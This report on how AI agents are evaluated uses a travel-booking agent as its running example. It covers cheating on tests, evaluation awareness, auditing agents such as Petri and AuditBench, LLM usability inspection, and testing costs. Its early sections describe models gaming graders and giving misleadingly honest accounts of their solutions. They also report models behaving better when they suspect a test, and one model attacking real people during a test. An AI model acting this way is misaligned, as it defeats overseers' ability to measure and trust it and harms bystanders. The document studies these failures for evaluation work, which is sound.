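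Asking a model about its cheating is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results, though it can't count cases it failed to notice.

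Reviewers can also miss failures because they never open the right transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A fourth incident was in a set of relevant transcripts that the scan had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million of these, or about 2%, for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

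Human readers also make mistakes, especially when they hurry. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader seemed to have a bug. A closer reading showed that the grader was right. The numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered.

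### When the model suspects a test

Scores and transcripts describe how a model behaved during a test, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently with customers. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

A model can recognise a test and still act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a measure of how often awareness affects behaviour, taken from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It had in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with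 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. A developer can't correct a test result without knowing whether the model behaved better or worse than usual, and by how much.

peralice measured the effect directly in a small experiment. The task was a honeypot, which means that it tempted the model to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also tells us what happens when a tester announces the test, which may affect a model more than its own suspicion does. Even so, a company that saw only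 the 7% would have greatly underestimated how often the model cheated without the announcement.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software through real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think nothing is real. An AI travel agent that cancels a stranger's flight in a test because the booking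 looks invented could make the same mistake with a real passenger.

Good behaviour has become harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. It would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

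A model that doesn't mention being tested may still know that it is. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found GPT-5.6 Sol much less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it knew it was being tested. The news site Forkast concludes that the model had learned not to say so, but the model may also have recognised fewer tests. In one of Apollo's tests, the model was completely wrong about what was being measured in about 70% of the samples where it tried to work out what the evaluators wanted. Test awareness may therefore distort results in ways that nobody expected.

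All these measurements come from automated tests, so they don't show how often a model recognises that a human expert is testing it. It probably does sometimes, because the travel company's three inspectors would be using a new account full of invented bookings and sending one awkward request after another, which few customers do. Unlike a scripted evaluation, though, inspectors can change their approach. An inspector who suspects that the agent is behaving better because it has recognised a test can continue an old customer conversation, spelling mistakes included, and make the awkward request only at the end. The company can then compare how often the agent fails on the same request in both settings. If the agent fails much more often in the customer's conversation, the inspectors' earlier results were too favourable, and so, most likely, were those of any scripted evaluation that used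 the same account.

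## How well can a language model do the inspecting?

The travel company's three human inspectors can change approach when something looks odd, but they have only two days, and the company's booking agent may change every month. If a language model could inspect the agent as well as they do, the company could repeat the inspection after every update. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on ordinary interfaces, and the early results conflict sharply.

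### A model against five experts

In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) gave GPT-4 screenshots of a flat-rental app and a language-learning app. For each of four tasks per app, the model received the screens in order and had to find at least two violations of each of Nielsen's ten heuristics. Five freelance designers inspected each app from the same screenshots, for $30 each.

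The researchers then merged the findings of GPT-4, the freelancers and five trained research assistants. They discarded everything they did not consider a problem, which left 246 problems across the two apps.

| Both apps together | GPT-4 | Five experts per app, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems found | 184 | 147 |
| False alarms | 95 | 9 |
| Thoroughness | 75% | 60% |
| Validity | 66% | 94% |
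| Effectiveness | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Most severe problems found (of 14) | 9 | 10 |
| Problems spanning several screens found (of 13) | 6 | 11 |

GPT-4 found more real problems than the five experts together and about four times as many as the average expert alone. But it raised ten times as many false alarms, so the experts scored higher on effectiveness (thoroughness multiplied by validity). Many of the false alarms came from misreading the screenshots. For instance, GPT-4 flagged the phone's own Wi-Fi icon as a problem and misidentified a banner as a button.

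GPT-4 performed equally well from the first task to the last, while the experts found fewer problems as they went on. GPT-4's weakness with problems that span several screens is more worrying for the travel company, because the ticket-repricing problem in the earlier walkthrough is such a problem.

### Why another study found so little overlap

Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, got a much less favourable result. Three specialists had already inspected a Brazilian website of maps and data about mining and listed 66 problems. The researchers gave GPT-4o 20 screenshots of the site and received 111 reports. They removed 43 duplicates and 27 false alarms, which left 41 problems. Only 14 of these matched the specialists' list, so GPT-4o found 21% of the problems the specialists had listed.

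The 75% and the 21% measure different things. Zhong and colleagues' list included GPT-4's findings, so every new problem that the researchers accepted raised GPT-4's score. Guerino and colleagues completed their list before GPT-4o started, so the 27 new problems it found did not raise its score. Adding those 27 to the list raises GPT-4o's share to 41 of 93, or 44%.

We can also estimate GPT-4's score against the freelancers' list alone. In the rental app, GPT-4 found 97 of the 133 problems and the freelancers found 76, so at least 97 + 76 − 133 = 40 must be on both lists. The same calculation gives at least 45 for the language app. Across both apps, GPT-4 therefore found at least 85 of the 147 problems the freelancers found, or 58%.

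*Will AI also replace inspectors?* (Campos, Marques and Nakamura, 2025) provides a third comparison. Four experienced inspectors and two models examined the same 16 screenshots of a prototype for a children's intensive care unit. Together they found 127 problems.

| Study | Model | Model's share of the human list | Model's share of the merged list | Humans' share of the merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
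| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-4 | at least 58% | 75% | 60% |
| Guerino and colleagues | GPT-4o | 21% | 44% | 71% |
| Campos and colleagues | GPT-4o | 33% | 41% | 57% |
| Campos and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 43% | 57% |

The choice of list matters, but the first two studies differ by about 30 points or more on either list. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers judged matches. In both studies, they read the descriptions and decided which ones referred to the same problem, which leaves plenty of room for judgement. Guerino and colleagues matched GPT-4o's "Dense side menu without clear organization" with the specialists' "Filters by region/state do not make sense". A stricter reader would have accepted fewer than their 14 matches. The model and the specialists cited the same heuristic for only two of the 14.

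The models also worked under different conditions. GPT-4 had to report at least 20 problems per task, which probably produced more hits and more false alarms. GPT-4o averaged fewer than six reports per screenshot and could not try out the site. Nine of its 27 false alarms were about missing feedback, warnings or confirmations, which nobody can judge from a still picture. Finally, the specialists had more expertise than freelancers hired for $30, so the specialists were harder to match.

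### Running the same model again

Additional runs of a model cost little, but they don't replace additional people. Zhong and colleagues repeated their inspection over three months and from two accounts, and each repeat found about 94% of the original list. The model is therefore reliable, but repeats probably add few new problems. Each freelancer found about 18% of the problems, but together they found 60% because they noticed different things.

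*Catching UX Flaws in Code* (Platt, Luchs and Nizamani, 2025) found GPT-4o less consistent when it judged source code. The model rated 30 early-stage websites against Nielsen's ten heuristics in three separate sessions, producing 885 usable ratings. Any two sessions agreed about 84% of the time on whether a site violated a given heuristic. But the model reported a violation in 81% of ratings, and two sessions that flagged violations at random at that rate would agree about 70% of the time. Two sessions that both reported a violation might also have found different faults.

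The model gave the same severity score, from 0 to 4, across sessions only about 56% of the time, although the scores were often close. A developer who fixes the most severe problems first could therefore end up with a different order of fixes after each run. Platt and colleagues measured only how consistent the model's ratings were, so their results don't show whether the ratings were right.

### A walkthrough by someone who never gets lost

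A cognitive walkthrough predicts where a user will get stuck. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) tested whether a model could make these predictions by attempting the tasks itself and seeing where it got stuck. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through six tasks in each of two apps while explaining their choices, and a second AI agent acted as facilitator and supplied the next screen. Ten people did the same with a human facilitator. They were ordinary users, not trained analysts, so the study compares models with a small user test.

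People completed 88% of the tasks, GPT-4 completed all of them and Gemini completed 97%. The models also took fewer steps. But the ten people revealed ten likely failure points, while 16 model runs revealed three in total.

The models navigated the apps too well to expose their faults. They had a record of every screen they had visited, whereas people misremembered where they had seen a feature. People who were unsure also opened several menus to see what was in them. When two parts of the language app could have contained a lesson about food, one participant said they didn't know what to do. The model identified the same two options, picked the more likely one and did not report that the choice might confuse users.

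In a follow-up, the researchers asked the models to rate how confusing each screen was during the walkthrough. When GPT-4 flagged a screen, the odds that a person also had trouble there were 5.5 to 7.5 times as high as when it did not. For Gemini, they were 2.2 to 5.5 times as high. Ratings of single screens, without the walkthrough, were much less informative. We can't tell from these ratios how many of the ten failure points the models caught or how many false alarms they raised. Still, the travel company should ask a model what a customer might misunderstand at each step, because watching it complete a booking may reveal little.

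### Do newer models inspect better?

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 41 working web interfaces. The models could click buttons, fill in forms and see what happened, which removes one cause of the earlier false alarms. The test software did not let a model finish until it had tried enough of the interface.

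Wang and colleagues judged each report by how well a coding agent could use it to repair the interface. Another model scored the result on a five-point scale. The average score started at 3.27 and rose by 0.14 to 0.22, depending on which model had written the report. Six people with design experience, who did not know which model had written each report, broadly agreed with the automated scores but put GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more clearly ahead. Chatbots were among the interfaces with the lowest scores after repair. The study compared models only with one another, so it does not show whether they inspect as well as humans.

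*Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (2026) compared three open models with a rule-based scoring program on 15,000 mobile screens and found weak agreement. The models' ratings of a screen also changed substantially depending on whether they were given a picture of it or a list of its elements. Neither the program's scores nor the models' ratings establish which problems are real, so the disagreement doesn't show which was wrong.

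In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists compared pairs of answers from several AI tools, and other models then judged the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but ranked the rest differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models also rated the tools further apart than the specialists did.

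### Models that inspect other models

A model can examine another model by talking to it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three AI agents for alignment audits, which look for hidden aims and unwanted habits in a model. The investigator agent uses chat, data analysis and tools for reading the model's internal activity. The evaluation agent builds tests for a behaviour a researcher names. The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel.

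Anthropic tested these agents on models in which researchers had planted flaws. The red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, and 88% of the evaluation agent's tests measured what they were supposed to. The investigator agent had a harder, more open-ended task, and *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that it succeeded 13% of the time.

Anthropic later released Petri, a free tool that automates much of an audit. As Anthropic describes it, a person writes a seed instruction, a short description of something to test. An auditor model then invents a realistic situation, plays the user, simulates any tools and adapts to what the target model does. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts and picks the most interesting ones.

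For the travel company, a seed might be an instruction to test whether the booking agent hides its mistakes. The auditor would ask the agent to cancel one hotel night, return a simulated message that all three nights had been cancelled, and see whether the agent told the customer. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, the first version used 111 seeds on 14 models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Unlike an attacker such as GPT-Red, Petri doesn't need a predefined harmful outcome, but somebody still has to choose the seeds.

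Targets sometimes detect that the auditor is not a real user. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) improved the seeds and added a check that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. However, some targets then missed the opportunity to misbehave because it came later and was less obvious. An add-on to the latest version of Petri can run tests with a product's real instructions and software.

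### How often do auditors find a planted flaw?

Petri can show that a model misbehaves, but without a list of the target's flaws, nobody can calculate what it missed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the flaws themselves. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

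The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was not told which behaviour to look for. It formed a hypothesis, probed the target, read the replies and revised the hypothesis. It then reported ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran this process 16 times for each combination of target and tools.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that identified the planted behaviour |
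|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that made the target appear more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The "honesty" tool, which altered a target's internal activity, often made the target report faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false alarms. The helper model was useful because the investigator rarely produced enough different prompts by itself.

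In one successful case, a helper model had the target write the user's side of a conversation, and the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator guessed that the user's employer mattered, so it claimed to work for several AI companies in turn and compared the replies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely did so with chat alone.

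In other cases, the investigator saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

The detection rates in the table are generous because a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. A developer who received those ten guesses would have to work out which one to believe. Some of the "wrong" guesses may describe real faults that Llama already had, so the benchmark cannot properly measure whether guesses are valid.

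### What planted flaws cannot show about natural ones

Planted flaws can be used to estimate how many natural ones remain, but only if both kinds are equally hard to find. For example, if an auditor finds half of the planted flaws and ten natural ones, there should be about 20 natural flaws in total. AuditBench shows how much difficulty can vary. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of targets and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. Ten finds could therefore mean about 20 natural flaws or about 45, depending on which group the natural flaws resemble.

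Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. Training had taught some of them to answer only yes or no, even when an auditor asked for an explanation. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a different method, which restored much of their ability to hold a conversation. One technique for reading a model's internal activity tended to improve more at revealing the rule when the model's general abilities recovered more.

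This is a correlation, but it suggests that a clumsily planted flaw can be harder to find than a natural one. Planted flaws can also be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave clear traces inside a model, while a natural flaw may be more diffuse.

Designers can plant only flaws they have thought of, but real flaws can be unintended, like the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A benchmark of 14 chosen behaviours therefore cannot show whether an auditor would notice a flaw that the benchmark's designers hadn't considered.

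The travel company could still use planted flaws to screen an inspector. It could give a copy of the booking agent a secret instruction to favour one hotel chain, then ask the inspecting model to look for faults. The company should not rely on a model that misses several obvious flaws like this, but it learns much less when a model finds them all.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose a model inspecting an agent misses 30% of its failure modes. Adding a second inspector that also misses 30% would reduce the share that both miss to 9% if their misses are independent, but would leave it at 30% if they miss exactly the same ones. The risk of missing a failure seems greatest when the inspector and the agent are versions of the same model, because the inspector might make the same mistake. For example, if both treat a cancelled fare as refundable when it isn't, the inspector won't flag the agent's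 answer.

The interface studies offer only indirect evidence. In Campos and colleagues' study, Gemini missed 52 of the 72 problems on the human inspectors' list and GPT-4o missed 48. If their misses had been independent, about 35 problems would have been missed by both models, but the actual number was 39. The excess is small, and some problems may be hard for anyone to see in a screenshot.

Zhong and colleagues' heuristic evaluation gives less support for adding models. When they ran the same inspection with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models added 43 false alarms to the list and no real problems. But GPT-4, ten freelancers and five assistants had already contributed to the list, so there may have been few real problems left to find.

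AuditBench doesn't settle whether audit results depend on the inspector and target being from the same model family, because its main experiments used a single investigator on targets built from a single model. A direct test would have inspectors from the target's own family and from other families look for the same planted flaws. As a precaution, Anthropic's Petri 2.0 uses auditors from two companies and judges from three. Both auditors run the same 181 seeds on each target, and all three judges score the resulting 362 transcripts. Disagreements between judges help a person choose which transcripts to read, but they wouldn't reveal a blind spot that all three judges share.

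### What a human reviewer adds

*Standardizing the Evaluation of Usability Test Results* (Kuang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of producing findings from usability tests. People worked alone, a model worked alone with either a basic prompt or a prompt to act as an expert, or a person reviewed the model's output from one of those prompts. Specialists then rated the findings on seven criteria. They rated findings from the expert prompt with human review significantly higher than those from people or models alone. The ratings did not measure how many problems each approach missed.

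Reviewing a model's list mainly removes false alarms. If a perfect reviewer had checked GPT-4's list in the two-app study, its validity would have risen from 66% to 100%, but its thoroughness would have stayed at 75%. Five of the 14 most severe problems would still have been missing, and the reviewer would have had to inspect the apps to find them.

In Campos and colleagues' study, human inspectors found 57% of the known problems on their own. Adding the list from Gemini's separate inspection raised that to 84%, while validity fell only from 92% to 88%. Adding GPT-4o's list instead gives 79%, though the paper reports 72%, apparently because it leaves out eight problems that Gemini had also found. Another group of people might have added as much as either model, but the study had no second group.

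The order of work may matter too, because an inspector who reads a model's findings first may be led by them. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator access to Petri's summaries, it probed the target only about a third as often in runs where it read them as in runs with chat alone. In half of the runs where it read the summaries, it used its probes to test ideas from them. With Petri's results available, the investigator identified targets that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified targets with an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. People may be less easily led, but the travel company can avoid the risk by having its inspectors write their own lists before they open the model's.

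## What does each method cost per failure found?

The travel company has to decide how much of its budget to spend on each of human inspectors, an inspecting model, scripted tests and customers. Nielsen and Landauer worked out the costs and benefits for ordinary software in 1993. For AI systems, some prices for test runs, red teamers and test users are public, but nobody seems to have published a cost per confirmed failure.

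### Why four evaluators and sixteen can both be right

Nielsen and Landauer combined their detection formula with typical prices. In 1993 dollars, a heuristic evaluation cost $4,000 plus $600 per evaluator, and a user test cost $3,000 plus $1,000 per user. They valued each problem found in a medium-large project at $15,000 and used their averages of 41 problems and a detection rate of 0.31.

With these numbers, the ratio of benefit to cost peaks at 4.4 evaluators or 3.2 users. Yet up to 16 evaluators or 15 users still pay for themselves. The formula gives these results for whole numbers of people:

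| | Problems found | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per dollar | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 evaluators | 31.7 | $6,400 | $476,000 | $74 | $469,000 |
| 16 evaluators | 40.9 | $13,600 | $613,000 | $45 | $600,000 |
| 3 users | 27.5 | $6,000 | $413,000 | $69 | $407,000 |
| 15 users | 40.8 | $18,000 | $613,000 | $34 | $595,000 |

Twelve extra evaluators cost $7,200 and find about nine more problems, worth nearly $138,000 in total. The benefit per dollar falls, but the company still gains about $131,000. The sixteenth evaluator costs $600 and finds a twentieth of a problem on average, worth about $730. A seventeenth would also cost $600 but add only about $500 in value, so the company should stop at 16.

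Sixteen evaluators is therefore the right number for a company that will test one version once and has no better use for the money. Four or five is better if the company will test several versions, because the $7,200 spent on 12 extra evaluators would pay for another complete round with five.

The cost of a redesign changes the best number of people for each round. If every round also requires a new version of the product at $20,000, the ratio peaks at 7.9 evaluators or 6.7 users, because a company that has paid that much for a new version should examine it more thoroughly. The upper limits stay at 16 evaluators and 15 users, since the redesign costs the same however many people take part. Those limits depend on what a problem is worth, and Nielsen and Landauer put them at nine evaluators and seven users for a small system where each problem is worth $1,000.

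The calculation assumes that a user finds as many problems as an evaluator, so evaluation looks cheaper only because its prices are lower. Those prices varied widely. One analysis that Nielsen and Landauer cite put a very simple user test at $2,600 plus $410 per user, so five users would cost $4,650, less than the $7,000 for five evaluators. In the Hewlett-Packard experiment, however, inspection took about 20 minutes of evaluators' time per problem, while user testing took more than six hours. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and the work of checking them.

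### What to count

A fairer comparison includes this triage:

Cost per confirmed failure = (set-up + running cost + triage) / distinct confirmed failures

Set-up costs include recruiting people, writing test requests and building a copy of the booking system. Running costs cover people's time and the fees for using a model. The cost per failure counts each failure mode once, however many bad outputs it produced.

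The cost per failure depends heavily on what counts as one failure. The prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe had a $40,000 prize pool and attracted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The prizes therefore cost about 15 cents per attempt, or $4.63 per successful attack. The researchers sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, which works out to about $1,480 in prizes per strategy. A strategy isn't quite a failure mode, but it is closer to one than a single successful attack is.

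Even $1,480 leaves out most of the cost, because it excludes the organisers' staff, the models' computing time and nearly all of the participants' labour. The prizes averaged $86 per participant, roughly an hour's pay for a professional red teamer.

The company also needs a rule for when a failure counts as confirmed. Dziemian and colleagues reran some successful attacks and found that many did not work reliably, even on the model they had originally fooled. In the public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, an attack that hijacks an AI agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. Such a rule keeps triage manageable, but the travel company shouldn't apply it to ordinary mistakes. If an agent cancels the wrong night in one out of ten hotel cancellations, the error rate is well below OpenAI's threshold but would still strand many customers.

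### What AI testing costs now

Individual automated runs are cheap. The 21,730 runs by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists costs from 31 cents to $180 for one pass through all the tasks in the airline benchmark that Kapoor and colleagues ran, depending on the model and the software around it.

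Other tests cost far more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one software benchmark once cost over $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. Developers also repeat tests, which raises the cost. Hugging Face estimates that running everything in Kapoor and colleagues' study eight times would cost about $320,000. The extra runs would measure consistency but probably reveal few new failure modes.

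Most of the methods researchers have found for cutting these bills aim to preserve the ranking of agents. One method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. That is sensible for choosing between agents, but a company looking for failures has more reason to keep the easy tasks, because an agent that fails one may have a fault nobody expected. Buyers should also check how a published cost was calculated, because *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that inconsistent accounting can distort comparisons between agents.

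Human red teamers charge by the hour or by the result. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, offers $70 to $84 an hour in its advertisement *AI Safety Red Teamer* and requires at least five years' experience. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats its whole set of biosafety test questions, to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI pays this price for one severe failure only if somebody succeeds, and it doesn't cover the time of everyone who fails. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes, more than four times the prize pool of Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

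If the human red teamers in Wei and colleagues' comparison spent two minutes on each of 1,000 prompts, the 12 vulnerabilities they found would have cost roughly $2,600 at Mercor's rates, or a little over $200 each before set-up and triage. We can't make a similar estimate for the strongest automated red teams because OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have published what GPT-Red and Anvil cost to build or run.

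User studies have the widest range of prices:

- The 1,395 participants in *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) earned about £11.50 an hour for an online task with a median length of 17 minutes, or a little over £3 each.
- *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) estimates that a study with 750 people in hour-long online sessions would cost $11,000 to $15,000, or up to $20 each.
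- In *CentaurEval* (2025), which studied programmers working with AI, 45 experts received about $40 each and access to the tools added $480, for a total of about $51 each.
- The eight-week biology trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), or about $12,400 each.

The three cheaper figures mostly cover participants' pay and leave out the researchers' time. The biology trial also took four people more than a year to set up and run, whereas AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR notes that most of the trial's costs were fixed, so testing another model with the same participants would add little to the total. Building a benchmark can be just as expensive. METR gives estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known biology benchmarks, although developers can reuse a benchmark for each new model.

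The $1.9 million trial tested one feared danger and did not confirm it, so calculating a cost per failure would make no sense. The result may be worth the money to a government deciding how to respond, but it would be poor value for a travel company that wants a list of things to fix.

### When cheap random tests beat careful ones

A run costs $1.84 and an expert costs $80 an hour, so the company might consider skipping careful test design and sending thousands of random requests instead. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2014) worked out when random testing is the better choice for ordinary software.

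The analysis divides all possible inputs into groups in which either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any. Random testing picks inputs without regard to these groups, so it tests some groups several times and others never. An ideal systematic method tests each group exactly once, but each test takes more work because a person or program must first identify the groups. Neither method uses advance knowledge of which groups contain errors.

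In one example, a program's inputs fall into 1,000 groups of equal size, 15 of which contain an error, and a systematic test costs twice as much as a random one, say $2 rather than $1. For *n* dollars, random testing finds on average 15 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ) errors, and systematic testing finds on average 15 × *n*/2,000 until it has covered every group.

| Budget | Errors found by random tests | Errors found by systematic tests |
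|---|---|---|
| $400 | 5 | 3 |
| $800 | 8 | 6 |
| $1,600 | 12 | 12 |
| $2,000 | 13 | 15 |

Random testing finds more errors at first because it runs twice as many tests for the same money and seldom repeats a group. Later, more and more of its tests repeat groups it has already covered, and systematic testing catches up at $1,600. If each systematic test cost $5 instead, systematic testing would find only about five errors for $1,600 and would not catch up until the company had spent nearly $5,000.

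Böhme and Paul also calculated how long a systematic test can take before random testing becomes faster on average, when the goal is confidence rather than a list of errors. To cover groups that contain 90% of all inputs, a systematic test must take less than about 4.1 times as long as a random test. For 99%, the limit is just under 40 times. Systematic testing is therefore easier to justify when a company needs to be nearly certain.

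These limits don't transfer directly to an AI agent. The model assumes that the same input always gives the same output, so one test per group is enough to show whether that group fails, but the travel agent may respond differently to the same request. Customers' requests also don't fall into equal groups, since most concern ordinary bookings and a few concern infants without seats or former surnames. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015), Böhme and Paul found in simulations that a systematic test can take significantly longer than a random one and still be worthwhile when a few groups are huge and very many are tiny.

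Most importantly, a good expert has some idea where the errors are. In the example, a random test has a 1.5% chance of finding an error. An expert whose guesses are right 15% of the time could spend ten times as much on each test and, at least at first, find as many errors per dollar. So the result is a good reason not to pay experts to test every kind of request methodically, but only weak evidence against paying them to test where they suspect errors.

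The cost of judging replies also affects which method to choose. Suppose a random request costs $1 and a carefully designed one costs $10. If a person must then spend $9 worth of time judging each reply, the totals are $10 and $19, so the careful test is less than twice as expensive. Random testing makes most sense when a program can judge the result, for example by comparing the final booking with the correct one.

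### Triage is often the largest cost

Cohere, which develops language models, has advertised $40 an hour for people to label unsafe outputs, including $10 in hazard pay. At that rate, a report that takes 15 minutes to check costs $10. Applying this assumed price to the comparison between GPT-4 and human experts changes which looks cheaper.

GPT-4 reported 184 real problems and 95 false alarms in the two apps. Checking all 279 reports at $10 each would cost $2,790, or about $15 per real problem. The experts' merged lists contained 147 real problems and nine false alarms, which would cost $1,560 to check. Adding the experts' $300 in fees brings the total to $1,860, or about $13 per real problem, of which the fees account for about $2. Checking duplicates as well would raise both figures and could make the experts' figure the higher one, but checking would still cost more than the inspection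 itself.

Replacing the human checker with a model doesn't always make triage cheap. Hugging Face describes a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce research papers. Each attempt cost about $400 in model fees. Grading it cost $66 with a small model as judge, but would have cost about $830 with a larger one, about twice as much as the attempt.

A cheap grader can also miss failures. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline benchmark's original tasks, presumably because the booking record was supposed to stay unchanged in those tasks. If the travel company graded only the final bookings, its agent could ignore a customer's question and still pass. The company would pay for the run without learning about the failure.

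Unchecked reports have little value. Before commissioning a test, the company should estimate how many reports its staff can check by launch. If they can check 100, a tool that produces 80 reports ranked by severity is a better purchase than one that produces 2,000 unsorted reports, even if the longer list contains more real failures.

### A plan for $20,000

Suppose the travel company has $20,000 to spend before launch. The prices in this plan are close to the published ones: $80 an hour for specialists, $40 an hour for people who check reports, $2 per automated run and $15 an hour for customers. The hours and failure counts are invented, so the totals don't predict what a company would find.

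| | Set-up | Running cost | Triage | Total | New confirmed failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | $400 | $3,840 | $400 | $4,640 | 10 |
| Tests of suspicions | $1,600 | $4,000 | $800 | $6,400 | 12 |
| User test | $800 | $2,850 | $600 | $4,250 | 5 |
| Retest after repairs | – | $4,000 | $710 | $4,710 | – |
| Total | $2,800 | $14,690 | $2,510 | $20,000 | 27 |

The company starts with its three inspectors, who work separately for two days each. One follows customers' tasks step by step, one looks for unusual bookings and one tries to misuse the agent. Their merged lists contain 30 suspected failure modes. Ten of these, such as the lack of a way to undo a cancellation, occur on every run, so the company can confirm them at once.

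The other 20 suspicions depend on how the agent replies. For each one, a specialist spends an hour writing instructions for 100 differently worded requests and a program to grade the results. If an inspector saw the agent cancel a whole hotel stay instead of one night, the 100 requests are all to cancel one night, and the program counts the wrong cancellations. As with the infants without seats, the company can then estimate how often customers will meet the failure. In this example, 12 of the 20 suspicions turn out to be real.

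The company can vary the number of runs for each suspected failure. If the agent fails on 15 of the first 20 requests, the developers already know enough to start fixing the problem. The remaining 80 runs would be more useful for testing a rare but serious failure, such as revealing a passport number, because even 100 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

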